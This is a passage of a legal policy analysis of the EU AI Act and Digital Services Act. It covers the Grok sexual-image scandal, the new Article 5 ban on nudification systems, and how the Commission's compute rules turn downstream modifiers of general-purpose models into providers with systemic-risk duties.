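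These images would matter more when the provider decides what to assess. A signatory of the Code has to consider them on the open track, because the drafters included them among their examples. It could still leave them off its final list by arguing that small, older models can undress people too, and that the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument would be weaker if the provider's model made the images much more convincing or let people make them with a single sentence. The provider could not make the argument at all under the wider definition that Hacker and colleagues propose.

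### Which other EU rules apply to the images?

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok in the EU. The Commission can investigate this without knowing how advanced Grok's image model is, because X's duties depend on its number of users.

Those duties did not prevent the scandal. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X therefore had no right to leave it out. The Code's open track has a similar weakness, because there too a company makes the first decision about which risks to examine.

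Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. She doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. That is a fair criticism of the handling of Grok, but the Digital Services Act does not require the provider of a small nudification app to assess systemic risks.

The AI Act now bans such apps. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The prohibition covers finished systems, regardless of the class of the model inside them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider breaks it in either of two situations:

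- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design makes that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it.

A person or company that uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the specific purpose of making such material.

Adequate safeguards can therefore keep the provider of an ordinary image generator from breaking the ban in Article 5. But on the Commission's reading, even the near-perfect guardrails that Hacker and colleagues imagine would not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. This difference is defensible, because Article 5 continues to bind a provider that later weakens its filters.

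Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for violating Article 55. Cuatrecasas explains that the AI Office enforces the ban against systems built into very large platforms and against systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore be responsible for Grok on X. National authorities handle most other cases.

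The ban came too late for the images from January, so any penalty for those has to come under other laws. How strict the ban will be is uncertain. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do about nudification apps on their services. This lets it put pressure on app makers that are too small for the platform rules to cover.

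Another set of rules requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), these rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A label may keep viewers from believing a picture is real, but the picture can still humiliate the person in it.

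### A company that modifies someone else's model

The nudification app can do serious harm even if its model is not in the class. Conversely, when a company further trains another provider's model, the new version can enter the class before anyone has checked whether the extra training made it more dangerous.

Section 3.2 of the Guidelines covers these companies, which the European Commission calls downstream modifiers. Under paragraph 62, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

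Suppose the original is in the class and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company spends 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on training it further:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 1 × 10^25 FLOP

1.2 × 10^25 > 1 × 10^25

The modification uses 40% of the original compute, so the company meets the criterion and becomes a provider. Under paragraph 70, the Commission then presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities because the original was in the class. That presumption satisfies Article 51(1)(a), so the new version is also in the class.

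The Commission never has to find that the modification added any risk. It writes in paragraph 65 that a modified model "can be expected to present significantly different systemic risk", which is a prediction about modifications of this size. "Different" could also mean lower. The company might have used its compute to train the model on contract law and remove its knowledge of virology, and its version would still enter the class.

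The total compute leads to the same result in this example. Under paragraph 121 of the Guidelines, a developer that starts from an existing model must count the compute already spent on it, which gives 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule in paragraph 70 matters more when the Commission has designated an original model that is below the threshold. If someone modified the widely used customer-service model, the Commission would presume that the new version had high-impact capabilities, even though the original may have been designated only because of its reach.

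If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the same original model would then become a provider, but would not if it knew the true figure. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original provider how much compute it used.

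### What does the modifier have to do?

The company in the example has these duties:

- It must notify the Commission, as a provider whose model passes the compute threshold would.
- It must carry out all four duties in Article 55(1).
- It must meet the basic duties in Article 53, but its documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added.
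- If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there.

The European Commission does not limit the Article 55 duties to the modification in the same way. The modifier could cite recital 109, which limits a modifier's obligations, in general terms, to what it changed. That limit would be hard to apply to a risk assessment, because a dangerous ability may come from the original model and the new training together. The modifier also starts with less information than the original provider and may never see the full Model Report on the original model.

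When the modifier submits its notification, it can argue that its version presents no systemic risks. On the Commission's reading, the argument could succeed if the modifier showed that the extra training left the version well behind the frontier, or perhaps that it removed the dangerous abilities. If the modifier had only added excellent filters, the Commission would reject the argument, but Hacker and colleagues would keep the version out of the class.

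Compute is a poor guide to modifications that use little of it but could sharply increase the danger. Someone might use 10^21 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the limit in this example, to retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That modification would not meet the criterion. But the criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider under paragraph 62, on the ground that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

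The original provider remains responsible for foreseeing modifications that do not meet the one-third criterion. The Commission justifies the criterion partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect the risk, which implies that it should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. The Code similarly lists removable guardrails among the sources of risk that a provider has to consider.

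### How the views handle these cases

| Model | The Commission's reading | Hacker and colleagues' reading of the present Act | Their proposed reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | Outside the class | Outside the class | Its danger could count as systemic, but duties would depend on the new scope |
| Model in a nudification app | Outside the class | Outside the class | Same as for ESM3 |
| Frontier model that can make sexual images | In the class | In the class, unless the provider proves that it presents no systemic risks | The images could count as a systemic risk |
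| Modified version of a model in the class | In the class; safeguards alone cannot remove it | In the class, unless the modifier proves that it presents no systemic risks | Would depend on the thresholds that legislators chose |

The Commission's approach works best for the modified model. A company can work out from its own training plan whether it will become a provider, and it has to look for dangers the original provider could not have foreseen. But it may have to do all this even if its version is safer than the original. The Commission can also learn little about ESM3 from compute and language, and ESM3 may need testing more than many chatbots do.

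Hacker and colleagues' reading is fairer to a modifier that has made a model safer. But it requires danger in addition to high-impact capabilities, so it can only remove models from the class. It cannot bring in ESM3 or an image editor, however harmful either proves to be, and the Commission would have to judge how well each modifier's filters work.

The reform lets a danger count as systemic whatever model it comes from, so it avoids that problem and also handles the overtaken model well. However, recognising a danger does not make anyone responsible for assessing it, and a scope wide enough to include ESM3 could also cover many small laboratories whose models are harmless. For nudification apps, the ban is a better answer than either reading or the reform. Making the company behind such an app assess its risks would achieve little, because the app's purpose is itself harmful.
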